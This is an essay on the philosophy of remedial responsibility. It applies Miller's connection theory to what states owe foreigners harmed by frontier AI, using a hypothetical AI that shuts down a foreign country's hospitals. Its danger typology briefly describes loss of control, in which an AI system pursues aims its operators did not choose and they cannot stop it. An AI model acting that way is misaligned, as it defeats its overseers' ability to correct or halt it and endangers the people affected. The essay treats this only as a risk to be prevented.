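# Remedial Responsibility for AI Risk: What States Owe Foreigners on Grounds of Causation, Capacity and Benefit

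## What does it mean for a state to owe a remedy?

Remedial responsibility is a special duty to put a bad situation right, which falls on some agents and not equally on all. Philosophers developed the idea in debates about global poverty, historical injustice and climate change, where some people suffer and many others could help. Advanced AI raises the same problem between states. Suppose a company in one country builds a powerful AI system that disables the hospitals of a second country, which has no AI industry, and patients die as a result. The second country has few engineers who understand what went wrong. A third country has many such engineers but had no part in building the system, and a fourth earns a good income from its investments in the company.

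The duty to get the wards running again and the duty to pay for the repairs and the deaths may fall on different states. The country with the best engineers could send them this week and still fairly object to being left with the bill.

### A duty that singles someone out

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller defines being remedially responsible as having "a special obligation to put the bad situation right". One agent can hold the obligation alone, or several can hold it together. It is special because it does not fall equally on everyone. All of humanity may have some reason to help the patients, but a remedially responsible state has a stronger one, and others can hold it to account if it does nothing.

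Singling someone out matters most when many could help. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, compares states to passers-by who see a man collapse in the street. Studies of such scenes found that the victim has a better chance with one passer-by than with six. Each onlooker takes the others' inaction as a sign that the matter is not serious, and if the man dies, nobody in particular has failed him. An authority can solve this problem, as when a police officer arrives and tells particular people what to do, and so can a shared norm that picks out one person to take the lead. States have no such authority above them, so the country with the stricken hospitals has to rely on norms, which Miller tries to identify.

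A remedial argument starts with a situation so bad that leaving it alone would be wrong, and only then moves to who should deal with it. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, contrasts this with reparation, which starts with who caused a loss or gained from it and then requires those agents to compensate the losers in proportion. In the hospital case, a state may therefore have to send engineers before any investigator has traced the fault, and the duty may fall on a state that did nothing wrong.

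### Cause, outcome and blame

People use "responsible" to mean several different things. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller distinguishes remedial responsibility from three other kinds, and Dzah discusses each in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (2017). The differences are easier to see in an example that Collins adapts from Miller in *Distributing States' Duties*, in which a member of a climbing team is injured and somebody must help him down. We can add that he was hit by a stone that a teammate's boot sent down the slope.

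If the stone lay hidden under snow and no careful climber could have expected it to move, the teammate contributed to the injury and so has causal responsibility, but nothing more. If she decided, for good reasons, to cross loose ground above the others, she also has outcome responsibility. The result is properly hers, even though she did nothing blameworthy. Miller's test for outcome responsibility is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the consequence, whatever the agent actually foresaw or intended. Moral responsibility requires fault, such as kicking the stone for fun or hearing the shouts from below and carrying on. On Miller's account, anyone morally responsible for an outcome is also outcome responsible for it, but people are often outcome responsible without being at fault.

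This doesn't settle who should carry the injured man, since the teammate may have broken her own wrist. Outcome responsibility also doesn't always create a duty to provide a remedy. In one of Miller's examples, a supplier wins customers from a competitor by selling something better. The supplier is responsible for the competitor's losses but owes nothing for them.

A government can be in any of these positions. One that approved the AI system after careful tests, knowing the tests would miss some failures, is like the climber on loose ground. One that received warnings about hospital networks and suppressed them is closer to the climber who ignored the shouts.

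### The links between a state and people in need

Miller's answer to the question of who should act is the connection theory. Remedial duties follow from links between an agent and the people in need, and each link is a ground, meaning a fact about the agent that gives it a reason to bear the duty. The 2001 article had four links and the 2007 book added two. Put as questions about the hospitals, they are:

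- Causal responsibility (2001): did the state contribute to the shutdown?
- Moral responsibility (2001): does it deserve blame for the shutdown?
- Capacity (2001): can it restore the wards, or pay someone who can?
- Community (2001): does it share an alliance, a region or some other association with the stricken country?
- Outcome responsibility (2007): did the shutdown follow foreseeably from its own decisions, with or without fault?
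- Benefit (2007): does it gain from the shutdown, or from the process that led to it, even if it played no causal part?

A link to someone's injury gives a person a reason to help, which is not yet a duty, but Collins explains how such reasons can add up to one. Suppose the climber who caused a man's injury is also his sister and the strongest person on the team. Causation, community and capacity all point to her, and together they leave little doubt about who should go down the mountain with him. Each link comes in degrees, and three weak links can still add up to a duty. The sister could have one even if slippery rock and worn shoes contributed as much to the injury as she did, she and her brother had not spoken for years, and she was only slightly stronger than the next person.

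The burden of helping also matters, and it weakens some links more than others. Collins suggests that we can ask more of someone who is to blame than of someone who is merely able to help. If the descent is dangerous, the sister's strength may no longer be enough to oblige her to make it, but her fault still would be. For states, this would mean that one that is merely able to help could decline a very burdensome rescue that a culpable state would still owe.

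### Why there is no master principle

Miller's mountain example shows why he uses several links instead of applying one everywhere. If the injury is serious, the strongest member should probably go down with the injured man, in case he needs carrying. If it is a sprained ankle, his closest friend seems the natural choice. If a teammate hurt him, she may owe him the trip as recompense. No fixed ranking of the links gives all three answers. A rule based only on causation would also require no one to help him if a storm caused the injury, and one based only on strength would let the teammate who kicked the stone finish the climb if someone else was stronger.

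The individual principles are also less simple than they look. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes Miller's observation in the 2001 article that "capacity" mixes effectiveness with cost. If the strongest swimmer on a beach is terrified of the water, it is unclear whether she or a slightly weaker but calmer swimmer has the greater capacity to rescue a drowning child. Ballivian would count only ability and opportunity, not cost. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, accepts "polluter pays" as a sound principle but denies that it can be the main basis for dividing the costs of global warming, partly because many of the people responsible for the early emissions are dead.

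Miller uses judgment in place of a master principle. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes the 2007 book as saying that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between links and that we have to rely on our intuitions about their relative importance. Dzah takes Miller to mean that all six links weigh the same. This seems to be a misreading, because equal weights would be a crude algorithm, and the passage Brooks quotes leaves the weights open from case to case. Several critics want a more definite order, usually with capacity first.

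Leaving the matter to judgment is riskier among states than among climbers, because friends on a mountain mostly want the injured man to get down, while governments want to keep their money. Miller notes that negotiators tend to choose whichever principle of justice suits their interests. Miller still thinks the appeal to principle does some good, because no government can openly propose that everybody act except itself. That rules out the most shameless answers to the hospital case, but the builder state can still appeal to capacity and the capable state to causation.

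### Can a state have duties at all?

A state can owe a remedy only if it shares enough of a person's capacities, such as thinking, deciding and feeling ashamed, to bear a duty. Collins holds, as many philosophers now do, that it does. States have clear rules of membership and procedures for reaching decisions that are distinct from the way any individual citizen decides. They act on those decisions through the officials whom the procedures authorise. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose account Dzah largely adopts, applies the same conditions to a state as to a person. It must have intended the act, been able to grasp moral reasons, had control over what it did and acted without duress. A state can meet these conditions because its legislature, courts and executive allow it to weigh reasons and revise its plans.

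Stilz uses an air crash to answer sceptics who say that group responsibility is only shorthand for the responsibility of individuals. On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. An inquiry found that the main cause was poor organisation inside the company, which led to the filing of a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees contributed, but none of them could reasonably have foreseen the disaster. Their individual responsibility leaves most of the crash unaccounted for, and only the airline can answer for the rest. The same could easily be true of a failure in an AI system that hundreds of people designed, tested and approved.

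The money for a state's remedy ultimately comes from people. Miller's climate lectures divide the work into two stages. An international agreement first assigns costs to states, and each state then spreads its share among its citizens by rules of its own choosing, for example by taxing the industries that do most of the polluting. The practical reason is that a scheme aimed directly at billions of individuals would give each of them an incentive to cheat, and no agency could stop them. The principled reason is self-determination. Decisions about taxes, jobs and who deserves protection from higher prices belong to domestic politics, and people are more likely to comply with arrangements they made themselves.

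Collins would give states less freedom at the second stage. If one of five teenagers doing odd jobs together carelessly drops a bookcase down the stairs and it breaks a child's foot, all five should lift it off at once, each as hard as he or she can. But if the debt for the medical bill rests purely on carelessness, the careless one should pay all of it. Where a group's duty has several grounds, Collins divides the cost among the grounds by weight, and then among the members according to how far each ground applies to them. If wrongdoing counted twice as much as capacity, two thirds of the cost would be divided according to wrongdoing and one third according to capacity. In the hospital case, a builder state that followed this rule would turn to the company before the general taxpayer. The rule is easier to apply to AI than to climate change because the people who made the AI systems are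 still alive.

A harder objection is that a state would have to force its citizens to help foreigners, by taxing them or sending them abroad. Discussing the American intervention in Somalia in 1992, the political scientist Samuel Huntington held that American soldiers should not die to stop Somalis from killing one another. Miller contrasts this with the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that a state is also an instrument through which citizens carry out a duty they already have, to help secure everyone's basic rights when the burden is reasonable. Miller agrees only in part, because he lets states refuse when the burden is too great, even if this leaves some people with no protector. Huntington was worried about soldiers' lives, so his objection has much less force against restoring hospital networks, which takes money and skilled labour.

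Strictly speaking, Miller's theory is about nations, meaning peoples with a shared identity who aspire to govern themselves, rather than states. The notes to *On the Duty to Reconstruct After War* (2016) report that Miller sees much to be said for giving nation-states the main global responsibilities, although the people who are responsible will not perfectly match the institution that acts for them. Brooks objects that other bodies, such as the Catholic Church, could bear remedial duties too. AI companies look like candidates on similar grounds. Their duties would not cancel those of states, because only states can legislate for the companies and tax them.

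### Frontier AI and dangers that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and in late 2026 very few countries build it. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind, though China produces the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most states, like the country with the stricken hospitals, build nothing comparable.

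A builder state can expose such a country to three kinds of danger. The first is misuse, as when criminals or a hostile government use the system to break into hospital networks. The second is an accident, which nobody intends, as when a system that manages patient records fails in a way its makers did not catch. The third is loss of control, in which the system pursues aims its operators did not choose and they can no longer stop it. The patients may suffer the same harm in all three cases, but the causal chain from the builder to the harm differs. In misuse, the chain includes a culprit who comes between the builder and the patients. After a loss of control, there may be no human culprit except those who built the system or allowed others to build it.

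Lawyers have examined this question further than philosophers have. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty under human rights law to protect life against AI, including a rogue system that no human controls, because the law covers threats to life whatever form they take. The paper extends the duty across borders by citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on their own territory. The court was considering environmental damage, so the extension to AI is the paper's own, though it is not far-fetched. The argument identifies the state where the danger arises, but it doesn't help decide what the third country owes because of its capacity to help, or the fourth because of its investments.

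*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is closer to the question of who pays. It examines how to compensate third parties whom AI harms across borders, a problem that liability rules confined to one territory handle badly, and looks for models in vaccine-injury funds, nuclear energy, finance and environmental governance. It focuses on how to design institutions, not on the moral grounds for charging one state rather than another.

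No published work seems to apply Miller's connection theory to AI risk between states. Published work has applied the theory to rebuilding after war, global poverty and historical injustice, so applying it to a new subject is not unusual. But the conclusions about the hospitals extend Miller's view and are not Miller's own. The theory fits AI risk least well where its definition starts from a bad situation that already exists, because the AI dangers that people fear most have not happened yet.

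## Can a remedy be owed before anyone is harmed?

In the year before the hospitals failed, the company had released its AI system, but the wards were running normally and no patient had been harmed. Miller's theory starts from a situation that is already bad, and at that point there wasn't one. But if the builder state owes nothing until patients start dying, its duty comes too late to protect them.

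Miller's theory can be extended in two ways. On the exposure argument, being at risk is already a bad situation that somebody has to put right. On the repair argument, a state that would owe repairs after a disaster owes prevention and preparation now. Either extension would take the theory beyond its usual cases, but Iwaki already applies it to ecological unsustainability, where much of the damage also lies in the future.

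### Is a risk already a harm?

*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) starts with a woman asleep in bed. Her housemate comes in and plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. If the woman hears about it, she may be frightened and buy a lock, and those are ordinary harms. If she never finds out, the housemate has still clearly done something wrong, but it is hard to say what the woman lost.

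Finkelstein (2003) answers in *Is Risk a Harm?* that she lost something she wanted. People want not to be at risk, and on some views of wellbeing, unmet desires are bad for us. Bowen replies with the case of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so he can ski. If it snows and he stays at home, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, most of us want to avoid risk because we want to avoid injury, so a risk that injures nobody takes away nothing we wanted for its own sake. Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* defends the desire account but acknowledges that the dominant view is against it.

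Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, appeals to autonomy instead. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away your option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way, and enough traps would leave you nowhere safe to walk. A country that can no longer safely connect its hospital wards to a network has lost an option in much the same way. Bowen objects that the sleeping woman was not choosing anything, and that playing roulette with a baby would be just as wrong. Hospitals treat many newborns and unconscious patients, so an account that leaves them out is of little use here.

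*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) reports the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's view that a risk may wrong someone but cannot harm them. On this view, talk of risk reflects what we don't know. Someone with all the facts would see only people who will get hurt and people who won't, and the second group has suffered no damage. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* answers a similar argument from the philosopher Rowe. Rowe imagines a man in front of a gun that fires if a lottery machine draws ball 13, and asks how the machine has harmed him if a perfect predictor could tell in advance that the ball won't come up. Stefánsson replies that in that case there was no risk. Stefánsson argues that a risk is real when an ideal reasoner with every available fact would still give the harm some chance, and that it can then interfere with someone's interest in safety just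 as a dangerous temperature can.

This saves the exposure argument for some risks, but makes it depend on what an ideal reasoner would think about an AI system, which nobody is in a position to say. Placani's own defence covers fewer cases. It holds that some risks set back the victim's interest in dignity, but Placani considers only people who endanger others in order to hurt them. That would cover criminals who attack the hospitals, but not the company or its government.

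The exposure argument does not depend on risk being a harm. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, give the example of a reckless driver who hits nobody but may still have done wrong. Miller's definition requires a bad situation, and having someone wrongly endanger you is arguably bad enough. Perry's objection does weaken the claim to compensation for exposure alone. American courts disagree about whether people can sue over an injury they have not yet suffered, and Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that such people should get nothing. A court could deny compensation and still remove the danger, for example by taking away the housemate's gun.

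The philosophers' cases are also closer to pure risk than most AI danger is, because foreign governments usually know about the danger. If the country with the hospitals spends money on backup systems out of reasonable fear, it has suffered an ordinary loss, which Perry could recognise too.

### From repair to prevention

The repair argument avoids most of this dispute. Suppose the builder state would owe working wards and compensation if the hospitals failed. It would owe these because the patients' condition would be unacceptable and the state would have helped cause it. If the state can foresee the failure, the same concern for the patients gives it a reason to act now, when it can do more for them.

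The state can reply that it will pay if the failure happens, and sometimes this is good enough. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend the philosopher David McCarthy's theory that we each have a right that others not expose us to risks of harm, and that anyone who does so owes us compensation. Someone who creates a one in ten risk that another person will lose 100 dollars can either pay that person 10 dollars straight away or guarantee to pay the full 100 if the loss occurs. Either way, the person at risk is no worse off in expectation.

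A guarantee works only if money can make up for the loss and the guarantor can pay. Both conditions may hold when a patient's records are lost for a week, but money can't make up for a patient's death. In a very large disaster, the guarantor may also be unable to pay, so the builder state has to act before the harm occurs.

Before a disaster, nobody knows whose system will cause it, so several states may owe some effort to prevent it, even though only one of them would later owe the repairs.

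### Four forms of remedy

What a state should do before anyone is harmed depends on the danger. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) describes an approach that divides risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For the hospitals, the hazard is the AI system, the vulnerability is their weak security, and the exposure is the number of patients who depend on the network. A state can reduce any of these, and it can also prepare to pay for harm that occurs.

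| Remedy | What it could mean for the hospitals | Dangers it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the danger | The builder state makes the company test the system and hold back an unsafe version | Loss of control, and any disaster too large to repair |
| Protecting those exposed | Engineers from any capable state secure the networks and set up backup records | Misuse, especially of open-weight models that nobody can recall |
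| Setting funds aside | The company or its government buys insurance or pays into a fund | Large accidents that could bankrupt the company |
| Compensating afterwards | The builder state pays for repairs and patients' losses | Smaller accidents with identifiable victims |

Compensation after a harm works best when the claimant can show what happened and what losses resulted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* cites an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. It was unclear which country's courts and laws should apply, but the case involved one victim and one false statement. Insurers have begun to pilot policies for losses from such errors.

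For larger dangers, relying on compensation can make matters worse. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems, although society relies on them to do so. The paper concludes that governments or neutral experts need to check developers' work in advance. A state that expected to pay only for dangers it had known about would have the same reason not to investigate.

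*Unbounded Harms* puts more weight on what happens afterwards, because no check can anticipate everything an AI system will do once people start using it. The two positions are compatible, since a government that tests carefully will still miss some failures and should have a plan for paying for them.

### When the loss is more than anyone can pay

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss abroad, and the liable party, whether a company or a state, could pay at most $100 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, but the expected compensation is only $1 billion, which leaves $4 billion a year uncovered.

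The gap also affects how careful the liable party will be. A safety measure that removed the danger for 2 billion a year would save foreigners an expected 5 billion but the liable party only 1 billion, so a party that looked only at its own costs would not pay for it. A larger disaster would not change this calculation because, as Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a company has no financial reason to care about further harm once the damage is enough to bankrupt it.

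Ignoring interest, a fund that took in the full 5 billion a year would hold 50 billion after ten years, a tenth of what it might need. This slow growth is one reason to pool money from many contributors, as some existing compensation funds do. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a rule that would suit such a pool: everyone who creates a risk owes a contribution equal to the expected harm, and the money goes to whoever gets hurt, so nobody has to prove which contributor caused the injury.

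Weil would have courts charge developers for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that showed it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk as well. In our example, if there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, one would occur every ten years on average, and a charge of 40 billion each time would make up the missing 4 billion a year. With only one near miss per catastrophe, the charge would have to be 400 billion, which the liable party does not have.

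The proposal is meant to make developers careful, and it would not help the victims of a later catastrophe unless somebody set the money aside for them. It would probably also work less well on states because, as Weil concedes, government officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

### Why compensation fails for extinction

If the loss were 500 billion dollars, a richer guarantor could in principle cover what the liable party could not pay, but no guarantor could do this for human extinction. As Weil notes, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, and nobody would be left to pay or receive the money either. The expected compensation is therefore zero, however much the liable party owns today.

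Paying beforehand looks more promising, since that is how Handfield and Pisciotta handle compensation for an individual death. In an example they take from McCarthy, scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. Once she is dying, no sum is likely to compensate her. But she might have accepted a small extra risk for a price, which the scientists could pay her now.

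Compensation for risk is difficult to extend to everyone alive. Some people would refuse to accept a risk of human extinction for any payment, and no payment could reach the people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

Extinction is also a problem for the repair argument. If a state owes prevention only because it would otherwise owe repairs later, it has no duty to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to receive them. It would then have a duty to prevent a disaster that killed a million people but not one that killed everybody, which is absurd. The argument has to rest on the reason repairs are owed, which is that people's lives matter and the state is connected to what threatens them. That reason gets stronger as the number of deaths rises, whether or not anyone survives to claim repairs. The exposure argument has an advantage here, because the people with a complaint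 are alive now.

Both arguments therefore imply that the builder state has a duty to reduce the danger, and to stop the project if it can't reduce it enough. The state can't fulfil this duty by buying insurance or setting up a fund instead.

A theory about sharing costs can easily leave this out. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, finds that philosophers of climate justice rarely discuss extinction. They usually assume that a just world would keep warming within a permissible limit, so they don't consider the worst cases. McLaughlin thinks they should reconsider because states have persistently failed to do their part. States could also fail to do their part in reducing the risks from AI.

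### When nobody knows the probability

The 1% in the example was invented, and nobody has a reliable probability for the worst AI dangers. *Unbounded Harms* calls this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities are themselves unknown. If the true chance were anywhere between 0.1% and 5% a year, the expected loss in the example would be anywhere between half a billion and 25 billion dollars. A state could not tell whether it was paying far too much into a fund or far too little.

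Anyone who pays compensation in advance has to know the size of the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta note that a promise to pay afterwards requires only finding out who was injured and who caused the injury. This favours a promise to pay afterwards when the probability of harm is unknown and money can repair the harm. Neither method works for extinction, so an unknown probability does not justify delaying prevention.

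A state can still make some decisions without an exact figure. If a safety measure removed the whole danger for less than half a billion dollars a year, it would be worth buying anywhere in that range. The state can also try to narrow the range by testing the systems. It seems fair to count this testing as part of what the builder state owes, since countries without an AI industry can't easily do it themselves.

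Another approach assesses risk without probabilities. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* distinguishes the probability of a harm from its normalcy, which is roughly how unusual circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur. If the hospitals would fail only after a series of freak events, the builder state has a stronger defence than if an everyday malfunction would be enough. Engineers can sometimes judge normalcy when they can't estimate a probability. This approach helps less with an AI system unlike any before it, because nobody yet knows what is normal for it.

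### Paying does not buy permission

Suppose that before pulling the trigger, the housemate leaves more than enough cash by the bed to cover the expected cost. Pulling it would still be wrong. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that buying the right to expose someone to a risk may differ from compensating them afterward. A purchase requires the seller's consent, and neither the sleeping woman nor the foreign patients have given it. A yearly payment also gives the patients no say in decisions about the AI system, and Douglas and colleagues argue that people who depend on others' decisions about such a system without having a say in them are at risk of domination, meaning that they live at the decision-makers' mercy.

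Money may also be the wrong measure of how much care a state owes. Shiffrin (2012) observes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that preventing harm seems to matter more than providing comparable and often greater benefits. Keating uses a similar idea in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* to defend safety rules that demand more than efficient precaution. In the example, efficiency would justify spending up to $5 billion a year to remove the danger. On Keating's view, the builder state might have to spend more, even if the AI system's benefits were large.

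Some risks are permissible without the consent of those they endanger, because the people who create them take proper care and the activity is useful enough, including to those at risk. Otherwise nobody could fly a plane over a foreign city. People who create permissible risks may still have to pay if something goes wrong. Weil points out that a company that lawfully blasts rock with dynamite is liable for flying rubble even if it took every reasonable precaution. International law also requires states to prevent serious harm across borders, and a state does not escape this duty by offering to pay. A government that contributes to a compensation fund every year while it ignores warnings about the hospital networks has done something for the patients, but it still has to act on the warnings.

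## When does a state count as having caused AI danger abroad?

Sending engineers to the hospitals costs money, and so does holding back an unsafe AI system. Most people would look first to the country that the system came from to pay. They would be relying on the contribution principle, under which those who contributed to a harm have a special duty to remedy it. "Polluter pays" is the environmental version of this principle. Barry, in *Applying the Contribution Principle*, treats the principle as a widely held view of what we owe to people in severe need abroad.

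Part of the appeal is fairness. If the builder state doesn't bear the losses from the failed wards, the patients will, although they had no part in building the system. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, has a victim say, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around", and the patients can say this to the builder but not to a country that merely has good engineers.

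Miller gives two further reasons in the climate lectures. The first is that having to pay discourages people from polluting. The second, more fundamental reason is that we are agents who change the world, and we should take responsibility for the results, good or bad. Someone who works hard in a successful team deserves a share of what it produces, and owes a share of the bill if the team damages its neighbours' land. Similarly, a government that takes credit for its AI industry's discoveries can't disclaim responsibility for the industry's failures.

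These reasons support different rules for a state that took proper care. The threat of liability makes a state more careful only if it suspects some danger and can do something about it. But a state can be responsible for the results of its actions even when it did not foresee them.

### Paying without being at fault

*Global deprivation—whose duties?* (2008) rejects Barry's principle, arguing that an agent that causes a bad situation has a special duty to pay only if it broke a duty not to cause it. On this view, a builder state that tested the AI system thoroughly and broke no duty would owe the patients no more than any other country does.

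In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb imagines that you leave your dog in the back garden for an hour, and it digs under the fence and tears up the neighbour's washing. You owe the neighbour for the washing, even though you did nothing wrong by leaving the dog there. Jubb also thinks that people who did do wrong shouldn't always pay in full. If you destroy an extremely expensive art collection, for example, paying for all of it might leave you unable to support yourself.

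Contributing to a harm doesn't always create a special duty to remedy it, either. Jubb gives the example of shoppers who switch to a new supermarket and put local shopkeepers out of business. Like Miller's supplier who wins customers from a competitor, the shoppers owe nothing special to the shopkeepers. Jubb thinks society as a whole should support the shopkeepers through a safety net.

Jubb deals with these cases by asking who has the strongest objection to paying. Contributors should pay when they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, when paying would not ruin them, and when the prospect of having to pay would not deter people from valuable activities. The last condition also protects third parties. If doctors had to pay the full cost of every mistake, they would refuse to perform risky operations, and patients who needed those operations would suffer.

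Jubb is writing about individuals, but the conditions also apply fairly well to states. Suppose another month of testing would have revealed the fault in the hospital system. The builder state could have required the tests at little expense, so it has only a weak objection to paying for the repairs. If no test could have found the fault, the state could have avoided the harm only by banning the system. Its objection is then stronger, particularly if the system also saves lives. It may still owe something, because the patients have a strong objection to bearing the whole loss. If a state owed something only when it had breached a duty, the patients' objection would no longer count once the state showed that it had been careful.

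### Who pays for old emissions?

Many of the early emitters are dead, so Miller asks who could inherit their share of the costs of global warming. Suppose my grandfather stole a picture from yours and it still hangs in my hall. I am not to blame for the theft, but if I know about it, I am responsible for keeping the picture. My family connects me to the thief, and today's citizens would need a similar connection to earlier polluters to inherit their share of the costs.

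States seem suitable to hold responsible, since they last for generations and can stop a factory from polluting. But they also change. Miller asks whether today's Germany should answer for pollution from East German heavy industry, and whether people should be held responsible for the policies of a government they had no control over. He therefore prefers to hold nations responsible, because their members inherit wealth and institutions from earlier generations and should accept the burdens that come with them.

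AI has a much shorter history, so the builder state and the company will usually both be around to pay. An exception would be a small company that releases an open-weight model and then closes. People could keep using the model for years, and the company's home state might be the only party left to pay. The question of control is harder to avoid, because China builds advanced AI and its citizens can't vote their government out. But they inherit the benefits of Chinese institutions, so Miller's argument would still apply to them.

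Miller also asks whether the emitters knew what they were doing. Miller thinks the risk of harmful warming had become common knowledge by about 1985, but notes that the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was still cautious in 1990. We can't blame nations for what they emitted before they could have known, but they may still owe a remedy. Miller compares them to someone who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. When lasting damage comes to light, he has to clean it up or compensate the victims. He might not have to if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process that produced the waste brought large benefits to the wider community. Miller's main doubt about charging early emitters is that their gases might have done little damage if later generations had not added more.

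AI companies would probably like the exception for large benefits, since they could say that their systems save more patients than they harm. De Smet, Dirix and colleagues describe a similar dispute about the world economy in *Globalization and responsibility for human rights*. The philosopher Mathias Risse defends the global economic order by pointing out that the poor have become much better off over the last 200 years. Thomas Pogge replies that men beating their families less than before does not make a system just. The patients in the stricken hospitals could give a similar answer, since better diagnoses in other countries do nothing for them. The exception therefore seems reasonable only when the people harmed also share in the benefits.

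### When did the danger become known?

For AI, the equivalent of 1985 is probably 2023. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious or catastrophic harm. A government that signed it would find it hard to argue later that it didn't know about the danger.

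On Miller's account, the link between emissions and warming was overwhelmingly probable by the mid-1980s. The 2023 statements were about harms that might happen, and no government could have predicted from them that a particular system would shut down particular wards. But they gave governments a reason to test AI systems, and a government that ordered no tests can't plead ignorance of what tests would have shown.

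Marques, a legal researcher, makes a related argument about states that use AI in cyber operations. Asking what a model's operators intended is of little use, because often nobody can explain why the model behaved as it did. Marques would instead ask what they could reasonably have foreseen when they deployed it. If a state deploys such a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, it should be responsible for any harm that follows from the system's predictable behaviour. Outside interference would break the causal link between the state and the harm only if it was highly sophisticated or unprecedented.

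A government may also know that criminals could misuse AI models well before it has any reason to expect a particular kind of accident. Each danger therefore needs its own date from which states can be expected to know about it. Ignorance can excuse a careful state from blame only if it created the danger before that date, though on Miller's view it may still have to pay.

### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

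A state can contribute to a harm in different ways. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish doing harm from enabling it and from merely allowing it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their view with a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill at the bottom, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If a rock already in its path would stop the cart and she takes the rock away, she enables harm.

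They ask whether Sue's connection to the injury consists in something she did, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from her action to the injury. Pushing the cart passes both tests, and standing by fails both. Removing the rock passes only the first, because the process that injures Bill runs from the cart and not from Sue.

Nearly everyone agrees about pushing the cart and standing by, whatever Sue knew. People disagree about removing the rock, and they are more inclined to say that Sue harmed Bill if she knew he would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland studied such judgments experimentally in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. Some philosophers think that removing the rock is morally the same as standing by, while others think that it is often as bad as pushing the cart.

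Barry and Øverland hold that someone who does harm must sacrifice the most to protect the victim, someone who enables it must sacrifice less, and someone who merely allows it must sacrifice the least. They reason that doers and enablers usually "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine without them. Doers also have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

Woollard broadly accepts the distinction but finds the idea of a causal process too narrow. In simple cases, Barry and Øverland explain such a process as a transfer or release of energy. But a registrar who marries a couple changes their lives without pushing anything, and so does a parliament that passes a law. Likewise, the makers of a faulty software update that shuts down a hospital ward seem to have done harm, even though they transferred no momentum to the patients. Woollard asks instead whether an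 intact sequence of facts leads from the action to the harm.

On Woollard's view, it also matters who owns the barrier. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and his own car is blocking its path. If Bob drives the car away, he harms Victor, and he must sacrifice more to avoid doing this than to avoid moving a car of his own. Similarly, an intelligence agency harms hospitals if it secretly disables security software that belongs to them. A company that stops giving hospitals free security software is more like Bob moving his own car, so it need not sacrifice as much to avoid doing so.

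### Builders, suppliers and open weights

Barry and Øverland developed their distinction for global poverty, but it also separates several things that a state might do with AI.

| What the state does | Closest comparison | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Its own agency launches an AI system that shuts down foreign wards | Pushing the cart | Doing |
| It repeals a rule that kept unsafe models off the market | Removing the rock | Enabling |
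| It sells chips to a buyer that it knows is preparing an attack | Selling arms to a violent regime | Enabling |
| It could block a dangerous release but takes no action | Leaving the cart to roll | Allowing |

The builder's position depends partly on the kind of danger. In a case of misuse, the builder has enabled the harm by giving criminals the means. In an accident or a loss of control, the builder looks more like someone who does harm, because the system keeps going after its release much as the cart keeps rolling after the push. This seems to hold even if an advanced AI agent makes its own choices, because the people who launched it knew it would act without further instructions, and the agent cannot be charged for the damage.

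The builder also depends on suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs many of the chips that frontier AI runs on. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Without these companies, the system that shut down the wards might never have existed. By Barry's test, they may therefore give rise to cost, though this is less clear if another supplier would have stepped in.

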